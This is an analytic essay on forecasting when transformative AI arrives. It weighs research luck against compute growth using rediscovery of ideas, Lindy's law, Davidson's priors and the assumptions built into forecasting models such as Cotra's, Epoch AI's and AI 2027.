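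Suppose someone today tried the first Transformer in a world that still used LSTMs, and implemented it so badly that it wasted nine-tenths of its compute. Forethought estimates that a well-implemented Transformer is about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM in an experiment of 10¹⁵ operations, so the flawed version would do worse than the LSTM, and the researcher might well drop it. At 10¹⁷ operations, where the gain is about 28 times, the flawed version would be almost three times as efficient as the LSTM. At the scale of a notable model in 2023, it would be about 35 times as efficient. Forethought concludes that nobody could have prevented the Transformer's discovery for very long.

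If that is right, the annual chance of rediscovery rises as compute grows, and Clancy's constant 10% is too low for this kind of idea. But while more compute makes a good method easier to recognise once somebody tries it, somebody still has to think of it and consider it worth trying.

A common objection is that the big ideas never needed much compute. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments whose final runs used around 10¹⁹ operations, roughly what one modern chip can do in a few hours. The early trials were probably smaller. If Davidson is right that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, they also don't need to wait until a method's advantage is enormous.

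*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best data on this. It lists 36 innovations in pre-training (the main stage of training) that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute in the experiments that each original paper reported. The experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they only reorganised calculations whose results were already known. About half would have been possible even if everyone had been limited to either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or eight Nvidia H100 chips.

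The catalogue doesn't include the original mixture-of-experts or multi-query attention papers. It has later versions of both ideas, which were much more expensive. Grouped-query attention took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took 1.2 × 10²³, about 3,000 times as much as the Transformer. The experiments behind Chinchilla took 1.05 × 10²³, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. This fits a pattern in which people have ideas cheaply and then refine them at great expense. (The Chinchilla result may not have needed so much. Porian and colleagues reproduced both the error and the correction with models of less than about a billion parameters.)

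Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than he reports. But researchers short of compute would have used it more carefully, so the figures don't establish the minimum each innovation required. He also doesn't measure how valuable each innovation was. The Transformer is in the half that took the least compute, and it probably contributed more than all the others together.

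A Transformer-like idea could have come a few years earlier or later on the same chips, which weakens the claim that compute decides when large ideas arrive. But the small scale of such experiments supports premise 4, because thousands of people can try an experiment that fits on one machine, and the same experiment gets cheaper each year. The compute behind a typical innovation has also grown only about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold, so new ideas have become cheaper to test relative to the budgets of the companies that would use them.

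Researchers sometimes publish ideas before anyone has much use for them. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson notes that researchers tested multi-query attention mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was seldom a problem, and that it became important only as models grew. Critics answer that anyone could have calculated the benefit in advance. Either way, developers didn't have to rediscover the idea, because it was already in print when they needed it.

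### Why good ideas stay missed

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and can beat better ideas that don't. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method for training them, in the 1960s and reinvented it in the 1970s and 1980s. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. But most of the field took little interest until 2012, when a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

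Backpropagation was thus a multiple, but its repeated discovery did little to speed up its use. Merton had seen the same thing elsewhere in science, where others often ignored a published result until somebody found it again. So premise 4 requires that someone else make the discovery and that other people notice it, believe it and be able to use it.

Still, the long neglect of neural networks is weaker evidence for luck than it first seems. It ended largely because computing power became cheap. The thousand reruns all have the same chips, so the outcome of Hooker's lottery is mostly settled before they begin. If a brilliant design runs badly on those chips, researchers will probably neglect it in every run. That would delay transformative AI in all of them without spreading the arrival dates further apart.

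Fashion is more likely to differ between runs. Most large developers now train some kind of Transformer, and a young researcher who wants a job or a large computing budget has good reason to do the same. Merton warned that if funders support fewer groups working on a problem, a solution that had looked inevitable "may become anything but inevitable". Continued work on an unfashionable alternative can then depend on a single grant or one persistent professor.

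Secrecy could make this worse. Clancy describes two cases in which politics divided science. During the First World War, citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year, so they were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. He got help in 1990, when Soviet mathematicians could speak freely to Americans.

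AI companies are much less isolated than that. Their employees change jobs, their products reveal a good deal, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods. Secrecy also helps here, since companies that can't read one another's results have to search for themselves. But secrecy can delay the arrival date even when every idea is known to someone in the field. If two companies each know a different method that improves efficiency tenfold, and neither knows the other's, the best model is ten times less efficient than it could be with both.

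### From waiting times to arrival dates

The threshold model can turn these waiting times into delays. Take an idea that is missing at the start, and let w be the average wait until somebody finds it. Let T be the 5.2 years that the run would take with the idea, and s the extra time it would take without it. A tenfold idea has an s of 0.87 years, and one as large as the Transformer's 352-fold gain has an s of 2.2 years. If the chance of discovery stays the same every year, then

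expected delay = e^(−T/w) · w · (1 − e^(−s/w))

This is the earlier formula for a required discovery, with a final factor added because compute eventually makes up for the missing idea.

| Basis for the estimate | Average wait | Delay from a tenfold idea | Delay from a 352-fold idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, copied after an announcement | 4 months | none | none |
| The Transformer, guess from its near rivals | 1 to 3 years | 1 day to 7 weeks | 2 days to 3 months |
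| The sizing error | 2.2 years | 3 weeks | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Clancy, important idea at 10% a year | 9.5 years | 6 months | 14 months |
| Clancy, ordinary paper at 2.5% a year | 40 years | 9 months | 23 months |

The cases from AI suggest that others would find a large idea within about three years, so missing it would delay transformative AI by at most a few months on average. The evidence for contingency suggests that others would take a decade or more, and that the delay to transformative AI would be between six months and two years. The AI cases seem the better guide for ideas close to what the laboratories already do, because so many people work on the same problem and can quickly tell when a method works. But there are only three AI cases, and somebody did find the answer in each, so they have the same bias as the list of 148 inventions.

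For a single tenfold idea, the disagreement hardly matters while compute keeps growing, because even never finding the idea would delay transformative AI by only ten months. It matters more if a research fashion leads people to miss several ideas together. If the whole field ignores a line of research that would have produced three tenfold methods, the longest possible delay is 2.6 years. Researchers would probably find at least one of three unrelated ideas before the threshold, but they would miss all three of these unless somebody persuaded them to reconsider the approach.

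## If a required discovery is still missing

Under premise 5, growing compute can make up for any idea still missing, so a missed idea causes only a limited delay. If that premise is false, and transformative AI needs something that scaling current methods can't produce, the arrival date depends on when somebody finds the missing idea, however many chips developers own by then.

### What the sceptics think is missing

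Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before leaving to start AMI. The company reportedly raised $1 billion to build "world models" (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A large language model (LLM) learns mainly by predicting the next word, whereas a world model would learn how physical things behave, well enough to predict what happens next. In a talk in Paris in September 2026, LeCun said that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*). He thinks AI will probably surpass people one day, but not in the next three years.

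LeCun supports this by comparing the data that an LLM and a child receive, and Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures. A typical LLM learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 115 terabytes in total. The child has therefore received more data than the LLM, nearly all of it about the physical world.

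The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what the eyes take in repeats what they saw a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent. Still, children learn how objects behave with almost no text, and LLMs don't learn that way.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for over twenty years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules like those in ordinary computer programs. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he said that AI companies have quietly been doing this since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. It had more than 500,000 lines, and a university study estimated that 98.4% of them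 were infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

If Marcus is right about this, premise 5 looks more plausible, because the idea he thought was missing is already in use. But it may not be quite the same idea, because most of that code manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model still does the reasoning.

Andrej Karpathy emphasises continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can't keep learning from its work as a new employee does. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predates the results described below, he said AGI was about a decade away and called the remaining problems hard but solvable. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks something more fundamental is missing. He argues that people invented language, mathematics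 and science with nobody to imitate, while LLMs get most of their ability by imitating what people wrote. He concludes that the brain uses a learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't yet found, and that this algorithm will need far less compute than LLMs do.

If Karpathy is right, the date depends on steady work on several known problems, and bad luck with one will partly cancel good luck with another. If Byrnes is right, it depends on one or a very few discoveries, as in the coin game that ends on the first head. LeCun's view falls between these, since he believes he already knows the direction but still needs to make it work.

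Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the opposite view. According to Infobae, he reviewed a hypothesis he had formed in 2017 and said in February 2026 that clever new methods matter much less than compute, data and the length of training.

### The hard tests that fell in 2026

Within weeks of each other, AI systems reached high scores on two tests that once looked like good evidence for the sceptics. One is ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI system in small game-like worlds without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) a best score of 0.50% for the models available at the test's release in March. Its July page on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness, the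 software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation's announcement, reproduced in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI has since reported 98% for Astra, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could explain only a small part of the rise.

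These results count against some of the sceptics' claims. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun describing an LLM as a system with a gigantic memory that doesn't invent new solutions. That description is hard to reconcile with Astra's mathematics, and would be even harder to reconcile with a result reported in a newsletter in November, if the report is correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, writes that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because a mathematician took part, even a correct proof wouldn't show what Claude can do alone.

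The tests provide much less evidence about the abilities that Karpathy and LeCun think are missing. Both use tasks that a computer can mark, which makes it easier to train a model on similar tasks. Neither requires a system to learn a job over several months or to handle physical objects. ARC-AGI-3 requires learning something new, but only within one short game. Astra managed this partly by keeping compact notes on the state of the game and the effect of each control. The gap between 63% and 99% also shows how much the score depends on the software that manages the model's context. Good notes may be an adequate substitute for continual learning, or they may stop working when there is too much to write down.

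Marcus welcomed those notes as the symbolic world models he had long campaigned for. He said the key question is how robust the ability is, and that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. There is some evidence of such problems in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted.

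A solved test shows that no further discovery is necessary for the skill it measures. It doesn't show whether scaling was enough or somebody made a discovery along the way, and OpenAI has said little about how Astra works. The difference hardly matters for a forecast made today, because either way one less thing could be missing. The 2026 results therefore make premise 5 more plausible than it was a year earlier, but the most important abilities on the sceptics' list remain largely untested.

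### Lindy's law

Even if a discovery is missing, it need not be far away, as Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He lists landmarks on the way to current LLMs, including the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the Transformer in 2017, and asks which of them AGI will share with LLMs. If the field went wrong with the Transformer, as some sceptics may think, AGI needs a new idea about as important as the Transformer, and the time since 2017 is a rough guide to how long finding it will take.

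The guide is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose the last idea of this importance is a years old and the next one will arrive in t years. The whole gap between them is a + t years. Nobody knows how far through the gap we are, so the law treats every position as equally likely. There is then a 50% chance that less than half the gap has passed, a 25% chance that less than a quarter has passed, and so on. The wait will be longer than t if the part already passed is less than a/(a + t) of the whole, so

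P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The probability reaches 50% at t = a, so the median wait is a years. It reaches 25% at t = a/3. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median of 9 years and a 25th percentile of 3. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives 16 and 5.3. These match Alexander's figures, and he points out that people who expect LLMs to be enough also think AGI will take about three to five years.

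He doesn't mention that the same formula also gives a 10% chance that the next Transformer-sized idea takes more than 81 years, and a 10% chance that the next idea as important as deep learning takes more than 144. The average wait is infinite, because the probability falls so slowly as the wait gets longer.

That long tail comes partly from ignorance. We can derive the same formula by assuming that ideas arrive at a constant but unknown rate, that every rate is equally likely to begin with, and that none has arrived for *a* years. Luck and ignorance of the rate then each contribute exactly half of the variance in the logarithm of the wait. A thousand reruns would all have the same rate, so they would differ only by luck. If that rate gave a median wait of 9 years, the idea would arrive between 1.4 and 30 years from now in the middle 800 reruns. With the same median, Lindy's law, which includes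 both luck and ignorance, gives an 80% range of 1 to 81 years.

The median depends on which past idea the forecaster chooses. Alexander also lists the reasoning models of 2024, which would give a median of 2 years. If AGI shares only the multi-layer perceptron with LLMs, the median is 59 years. Byrnes's missing algorithm could have that little in common with an LLM, or even less, since he expects it to resemble the brain's. The law doesn't determine this choice, so the forecaster has to judge how much of current AI is on the right track.

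An idea as important as the Transformer also might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two such ideas, say one for continual learning and one for world models, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of finding both within t years is the square of the chance of finding a particular one. The median wait then rises from 9 years to about 22, and the 25th percentile from 3 to 9.

### Treating research as a series of trials

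Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a more careful version of this reasoning for AGI as a whole. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, who knows only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet succeeded. He treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

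The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession. The 18th-century mathematician used it to work out the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. Each further failure lowers it slightly, and the chance of getting through all sixteen years to the end of 2036 without AGI is

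65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Lindy's law with a = 64 gives the same answer because it is in effect the continuous-time version of Laplace's rule.

Davidson thinks 20% is far too high. With no failures yet, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance, so in 1956 it would have predicted AGI within a year as confidently as a coin toss. His general rule replaces this with a first-trial probability of 1/N, which expresses how difficult the problem looked before anyone started:

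chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failures reduce the estimate. Davidson prefers a v of 1 or slightly less. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364, and the chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by then.

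A year in which research effort grows quickly should perhaps count for more than a quiet one. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with trials defined by research and by compute. These are his estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
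| A 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run | 2% | 13% | 22% |

After weighing these together and allowing that AGI may be impossible, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about a 20% chance by 2100.

The most important input, N, is also the hardest to justify. The calendar-year estimate is 12% if N is 50 and 1.5% if N is 1,000. Davidson looked for guidance in four groups of comparable problems, including ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and notable mathematical conjectures. Eleven successful technologies took a median of 75 years, and mathematicians have settled the conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. The list of technologies leaves out those that failed, and AGI may have little in common with a conjecture.

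The method also uses only one fact about AI, which is that nobody has built AGI yet. If we repeat the calendar-year calculation at the end of 2025, with five more failures and eleven years left, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. The method treats those five years, which included ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, the same as five years of the 1960s. Davidson deliberately built it as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and it makes a poor forecast on its own.

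Compute has also grown faster than he allowed for. In his more cautious scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the fourfold yearly growth of the past decade, developers would reach that level around the start of 2026. In his more aggressive scenario, the 2036 run would use about 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3, a level developers would reach around 2031 at the same rate. If each rise in compute is a trial, the trials are happening sooner than he assumed.

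### More researchers, harder ideas

Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule applies equally to Lindy's law. In 2018, when the Transformer was a year old, the law would have given a 50% chance of another idea just as important by 2019. A sensible person would have expected such ideas to be rare. Suppose that person thought, before 2017, that the next one had a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. Adding those twenty years to the nine that have passed gives

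P(wait > t) = 29 / (29 + t)

The median wait is now 29 years instead of 9, and the 25th percentile is almost 10. Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait, but it's an upper bound only for someone with no reason to think such ideas are rare.

The easy ideas may be gone, but the number of researchers usually grows enough to keep advances coming at a roughly constant pace. He expects faster progress in AI because the number of researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems are beginning to contribute as well.

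Davidson's preferred measure of growth in AI research is the number of peer-reviewed papers, which rose by 11.4% a year over two decades. If the number of researchers has grown at that rate since 2017 and continues to do so, the field will do as much research in the next 4.5 years as it did in the past nine. Applying Lindy's law to researcher-years instead of calendar years would therefore cut the median wait from nine years to 4.5.

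That assumes an hour of research is as likely to produce a breakthrough as it was in 2017. Davidson's own rule accounts for ideas getting harder to find by counting each 1% rise in total research as one trial, however large the total already is. With steady growth, the number of trials each year is then constant, which brings back the original 9 years. So Alexander's claim that the two effects cancel is correct under one reasonable assumption about how fast ideas get harder to find. Davidson supports this assumption with 20th-century research, where the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. AI research may not follow that pattern, and we can't tell from a count of researchers how many are looking for the missing idea.

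### Multiplying probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders break the problem into ten events that must all happen by 2043. They estimate the probability of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first factor, 0.60, is the chance that researchers invent the necessary algorithms in time. The next four are the chances of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (0.40), running it for less than $25 an hour (0.16), building cheap and capable robots (0.60), and having enough chips and power (0.46). The last five are the chances of avoiding disruption by regulation, a deliberate slowdown, war, pandemics, and economic depression.

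In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely," Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are confident that an idea is missing. Engineers had worked for decades on walking robots and self-driving cars, and no one could explain exactly what was lacking. Researchers couldn't simulate a worm with 302 neurons well enough to make it crawl, even with a complete map of its nervous system. On the other hand, the field had invented the Transformer and other important methods within about ten years of starting to use graphics chips, and twenty years remained. As a compromise, they put the chance of inventing the necessary algorithms by 2043 at 60%, which they called optimistic.

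This very pessimistic paper nearly agrees with Alexander about the missing idea. From 2026, Lindy's law gives a 65% chance of another Transformer-sized idea by 2043, and a 52% chance of one as important as deep learning. If the algorithms were certain to arrive in time, the paper's total probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Nearly all its pessimism comes from the other nine factors and from a demanding definition, under which AI must already do almost all human work, including physical work, at human-level cost.

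Most criticism of the method concerns how the factors depend on one another. A learning algorithm good enough for AGI might also learn quickly and run cheaply, so success with the first factor could bring success with the second and third. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities are conditional and already allow for this. They assume, for instance, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world would. Using conditional probabilities is right in principle, but people find it hard to estimate a probability while imagining that several surprising things have already happened. If success with the algorithms raised the second and third factors to 70% each, the product of the first three would rise from 3.8% to 29%.

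Giving each factor its own threshold is also a problem, because strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. Suppose hardware turns out ten times too expensive for AGI, but the algorithms turn out a hundred times more efficient than required. Together they are good enough, even though the hardware misses its threshold. The paper handles the clearest case of this by combining software and hardware into one factor for running costs, but the same compensation could occur between other factors, such as learning speed and the supply of chips.

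### How far apart the estimates are

To compare the methods, we can turn the 60% into a waiting time. If the chance of finding the algorithms is the same every year, and the chance of finding them within twenty years is 60%, the average wait is about 22 years and the median is 15.

| Basis for the estimate | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law from the Transformer, counting researcher-years | 4.5 years | 76% |
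| Lindy's law from the Transformer | 9 years | 53% |
| Algorithms factor of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 15 years | 37% |
| Lindy's law from deep learning | 16 years | 38% |
| Two Transformer-sized ideas | 22 years | 28% |
| Lindy's law from the Transformer, if such ideas are rare | 29 years | 26% |

All of these waits are much longer than the one to three years suggested by past discoveries in AI. Those discoveries were close to what laboratories were already doing, and nobody can say whether an idea that hasn't been found is equally close. The longer waits therefore seem the better guide here, though the methods behind them are crude.

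A forecaster also has to multiply the chance of a long wait by the chance that a required discovery is missing. Suppose the chance that one is missing is one in four. Lindy's law, applied from the Transformer, then gives a 16% chance that the missing idea delays transformative AI beyond the 5.2 years that scaling takes in the threshold example, and an 8% chance that the wait lasts more than twenty years. In the same example, luck moves the date by about five months when progress comes from many small gains. So even someone who thinks premise 5 is probably true should expect most of the very late dates to come from the chance that it's false.

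### Whether progress would resume where it stopped

Alexander thinks a missing idea might cause little delay even if LLMs can't reach AGI. As long as LLMs improve with scale, he thinks companies won't risk their budgets on anything else. If improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which one will work and progress will continue from the same point at the same rate. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says most of that time went on scaling up, and the compute is now there.

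He is probably right about the compute. Chips that developers bought for LLMs can usually train something else, so a company that found a better method in 2030 could try it at full scale almost immediately. Reasoning models are a partial precedent, since OpenAI built several of them on a base model it already had.

Reasoning models kept the Transformer, however. Researchers switching to a completely new design would lose some of what they have learned about training Transformers since 2017, including how to choose learning rates and how to divide compute between model size and data. Correcting the error about that last choice took 26 months, even with the whole field using the same design. A new design might also run badly on chips that manufacturers have optimised for Transformers. If solving these problems took two years, transformative AI would arrive two years later than the date of the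 discovery suggests. The new rate of progress need not match the old one, either. Byrnes would expect it to be much faster, since he thinks the missing algorithm needs little compute.

A few months of confusion would be enough only if a suitable proposal already exists. Sometimes one does. Mixture-of-experts models were proposed decades before there was enough compute to make them useful. But that example comes from the proposals that eventually worked, so it is weak evidence about whether the right one exists now. According to Alliancy, LeCun says the big companies are stuck with the dominant approach because any company that left it would risk falling behind. Alexander agrees that they won't leave it while LLMs are improving. If so, the alternatives will be small and poorly tested when the companies need them, except for a few with backing like AMI's.

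The expected delay depends on when the search begins. The earlier formula for a required discovery assumes that researchers look for it while scaling continues. If nobody searches seriously until scaling stops, the expected delay is the full average wait. It rises from half a year to three years for a discovery with an average wait of three years, and from five years to nine for one with an average wait of nine years.

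Companies might also fail to notice that scaling has stopped working. If LLMs lack only the ability to learn a job over months, their scores in mathematics and programming could keep rising for years. Companies would have no reason to doubt scaling or search for alternatives until it became clear that these high-scoring systems still couldn't replace workers.

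## How forecasting models represent research luck

Forecasters who simulate the future of AI thousands of times often get arrival dates that spread over decades. In nearly all the well-known models, that spread measures the forecaster's ignorance rather than luck. The program gives each run its own facts, such as a faster average pace of research or a lower threshold for transformative AI, and after that nothing in the run happens by chance. The spread is easy to mistake for a measure of luck because simulating the future many times resembles the rerun experiment.

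### One draw or many

Suppose algorithms gain either 0.3 or 0.7 orders of magnitude in a year, and a coin toss decides which. A program can toss the coin once at the start of each run, or toss it again every year. The total gain after t years is then

one toss per run: r × t

a new toss every year: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

With one toss per run, half the runs gain 0.3 every year and half gain 0.7. On a graph, they form two straight lines that start at the same point and move apart. A model that picks r from a continuous range produces a fan of such lines. With a toss every year, each line is jagged, but the lines stay fairly close together because a run with some bad years usually has good ones too.

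After one year, the standard deviation is 0.2 orders of magnitude whether runs use a single toss or yearly tosses. After ten years, the runs with a single toss have gained either 3 or 7 orders of magnitude, a standard deviation of 2. The runs with yearly tosses have gained 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.63, and only one in 1,024 has gained as little as 3. The standard deviation grows in proportion to time with a single toss, but only in proportion to the square root of time with yearly tosses.

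In the threshold example, 6 orders of magnitude remain and compute adds 0.65 a year. A single coin toss puts arrival either 4.4 or 6.3 years away, a standard deviation of 0.94 years. With yearly tosses, the standard deviation is 0.40 years. If 12 orders of magnitude remained, the standard deviation would be 1.9 years with a single toss and 0.56 years with yearly tosses.

A single coin toss whose result holds for every year represents ignorance, which one year of good data would remove. Tossing again each year represents luck, because data about past tosses doesn't help predict the next one.

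### What the models leave to chance

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors has no research luck in it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes, she took the compute needed to train a network as powerful as a brain and lowered it over time to allow for better algorithms. With the 30% yearly improvement she expected, this is roughly

compute needed in year t = R / 1.3^(t − 2020)

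where R is the compute needed with the methods of 2020. Cotra was very unsure of R and spread her probability over many orders of magnitude. But algorithms improve along a smooth curve whatever R is, so no run can miss a discovery or make one early.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) replaces the brain with a test of writing. It estimates how much compute a model would need to write scientific text that a human judge couldn't tell from a scientist's. Its rule for algorithms is

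gain in year t = L × (1 − e^(−v/L)), with v = 10^(r × (t − 2022))

Here v is the gain there would be if progress never slowed, and L is the largest possible gain from better algorithms. The gain follows v closely at first and levels off as it nears L. At the start of each run, the program draws r and L, along with the growth of spending, a ceiling on spending, the benefit from specialised chips, and the compute that transformative AI needs. With the middle values in the published specification, algorithms improve about 2.3-fold a year at first and can never become more than about 160,000 times as efficient as in 2022. The yearly updates contain no random term, so each run is one smooth line in the fan.

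Epoch AI had to adjust the compute requirement for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI, even with training runs of 10²⁵ operations. The adjustment treated the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process whose rate rises with the size of training runs, so a large enough run might still fail for a while through bad luck. The simulation itself leaves out this luck, and transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement.

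Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) lets research speed up as AI takes over more of it. Under its rule for software, each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, so that

software efficiency = k × W^p

where W is all the research done so far and k and p are constants. The description in AI Futures Project's review of earlier models mentions no random shocks, though only the code could settle whether there are any.

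*GATE* uses a closely related equation, with S for software efficiency and I for spending on software research:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

(When λ is 1, this leads to Davidson's rule, with p = 1/φ.) None of the paper's update rules has a random term. An imaginary planner decides all investment and, in the basic version, already knows how AI will progress. Users can switch on an "uncertainty add-on", in which the planner considers several possible curves linking compute to the share of work AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but only one reaches full automation and the others level off. The planner invests more cautiously and gradually rules out the wrong curves.

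The true curve is fixed from the start, so every run with the same settings would produce the same date. The paper says this lets users study "surprise" breakthroughs, but they surprise only the planner. Luck would matter most for breakthroughs that open up new abilities, and the paper acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute doesn't distinguish these from improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities.

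The models in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) underlie *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. They predict a narrower milestone, when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extrapolates METR's time horizons, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland's central guess is that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 years of working time, which is 16.3 doublings away. The first doubling takes 4.5 months on the central estimate. After that, doublings might all take the same time, or each might take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

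| Pattern of growth | Lifland's probability, April 2025 | Time for 16.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% faster | 45% | 3.1 years |
| Constant | 45% | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 10% | 14 years |

These times leave out the model's other adjustments, such as the speed-up from AI helping with research. In the original version, the program picked one growth pattern for the whole run. In the version used since May 2025, the chance that growth has started to accelerate rises with the time horizon, which sounds like a random event within the run. The description doesn't make clear whether the program sets the point where acceleration starts in advance or tests for it along the way, but the dates would be the same. In either case, the draw represents ignorance, because Lifland and Jurkovic treat acceleration as a feature of long tasks that would be present in every rerun.

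Adding luck to this model would be easy. If the length of each doubling varied independently, with a standard deviation of half the average length, the total time under constant growth would have a standard deviation of nine months and an 80% range about two years wide. By comparison, Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for the current doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, gives a total of 3.4 to 12 years.

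Their more detailed model adds up the time needed to cross a series of gaps, such as learning to handle large codebases and learning to work without outside feedback. Lifland estimates that the feedback gap will take 6 months, with an 80% range from under one month to 45 months. A single draw from this range covers both the gap's difficulty and the researchers' luck, so the model may include some research luck without separating it from difficulty. The draws are positively correlated because if one gap is harder than expected, the others probably are too. That is sensible for difficulty, but luck on separate problems would be closer to independent and would partly cancel out.

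In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced these models with the AI Futures Model. It still extrapolates METR's horizons, but ties them to effective compute and calculates software progress from coding labour, experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). It runs many simulations with different parameter settings, and AI Futures Project describes no shocks within them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, asks in the same post whether they should "model new paradigms as a % chance per year of changing the slope", which suggests they don't yet. This omission matters more here than in a model driven by compute, because most of the progress towards AGI in most of these simulations comes from software.

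The models' dates refer to different milestones:

| Model | Milestone | Median (80% range where known) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 2029 (2025 to 2084) |
| *GATE*, median inputs | AGI | 2034 |
| *AI 2027*, time horizons, May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029 (2026 to 2052) |
| *AI 2027*, gaps, May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (2026 to 2095) |
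| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Apparently full automation of coding | Late 2030 |

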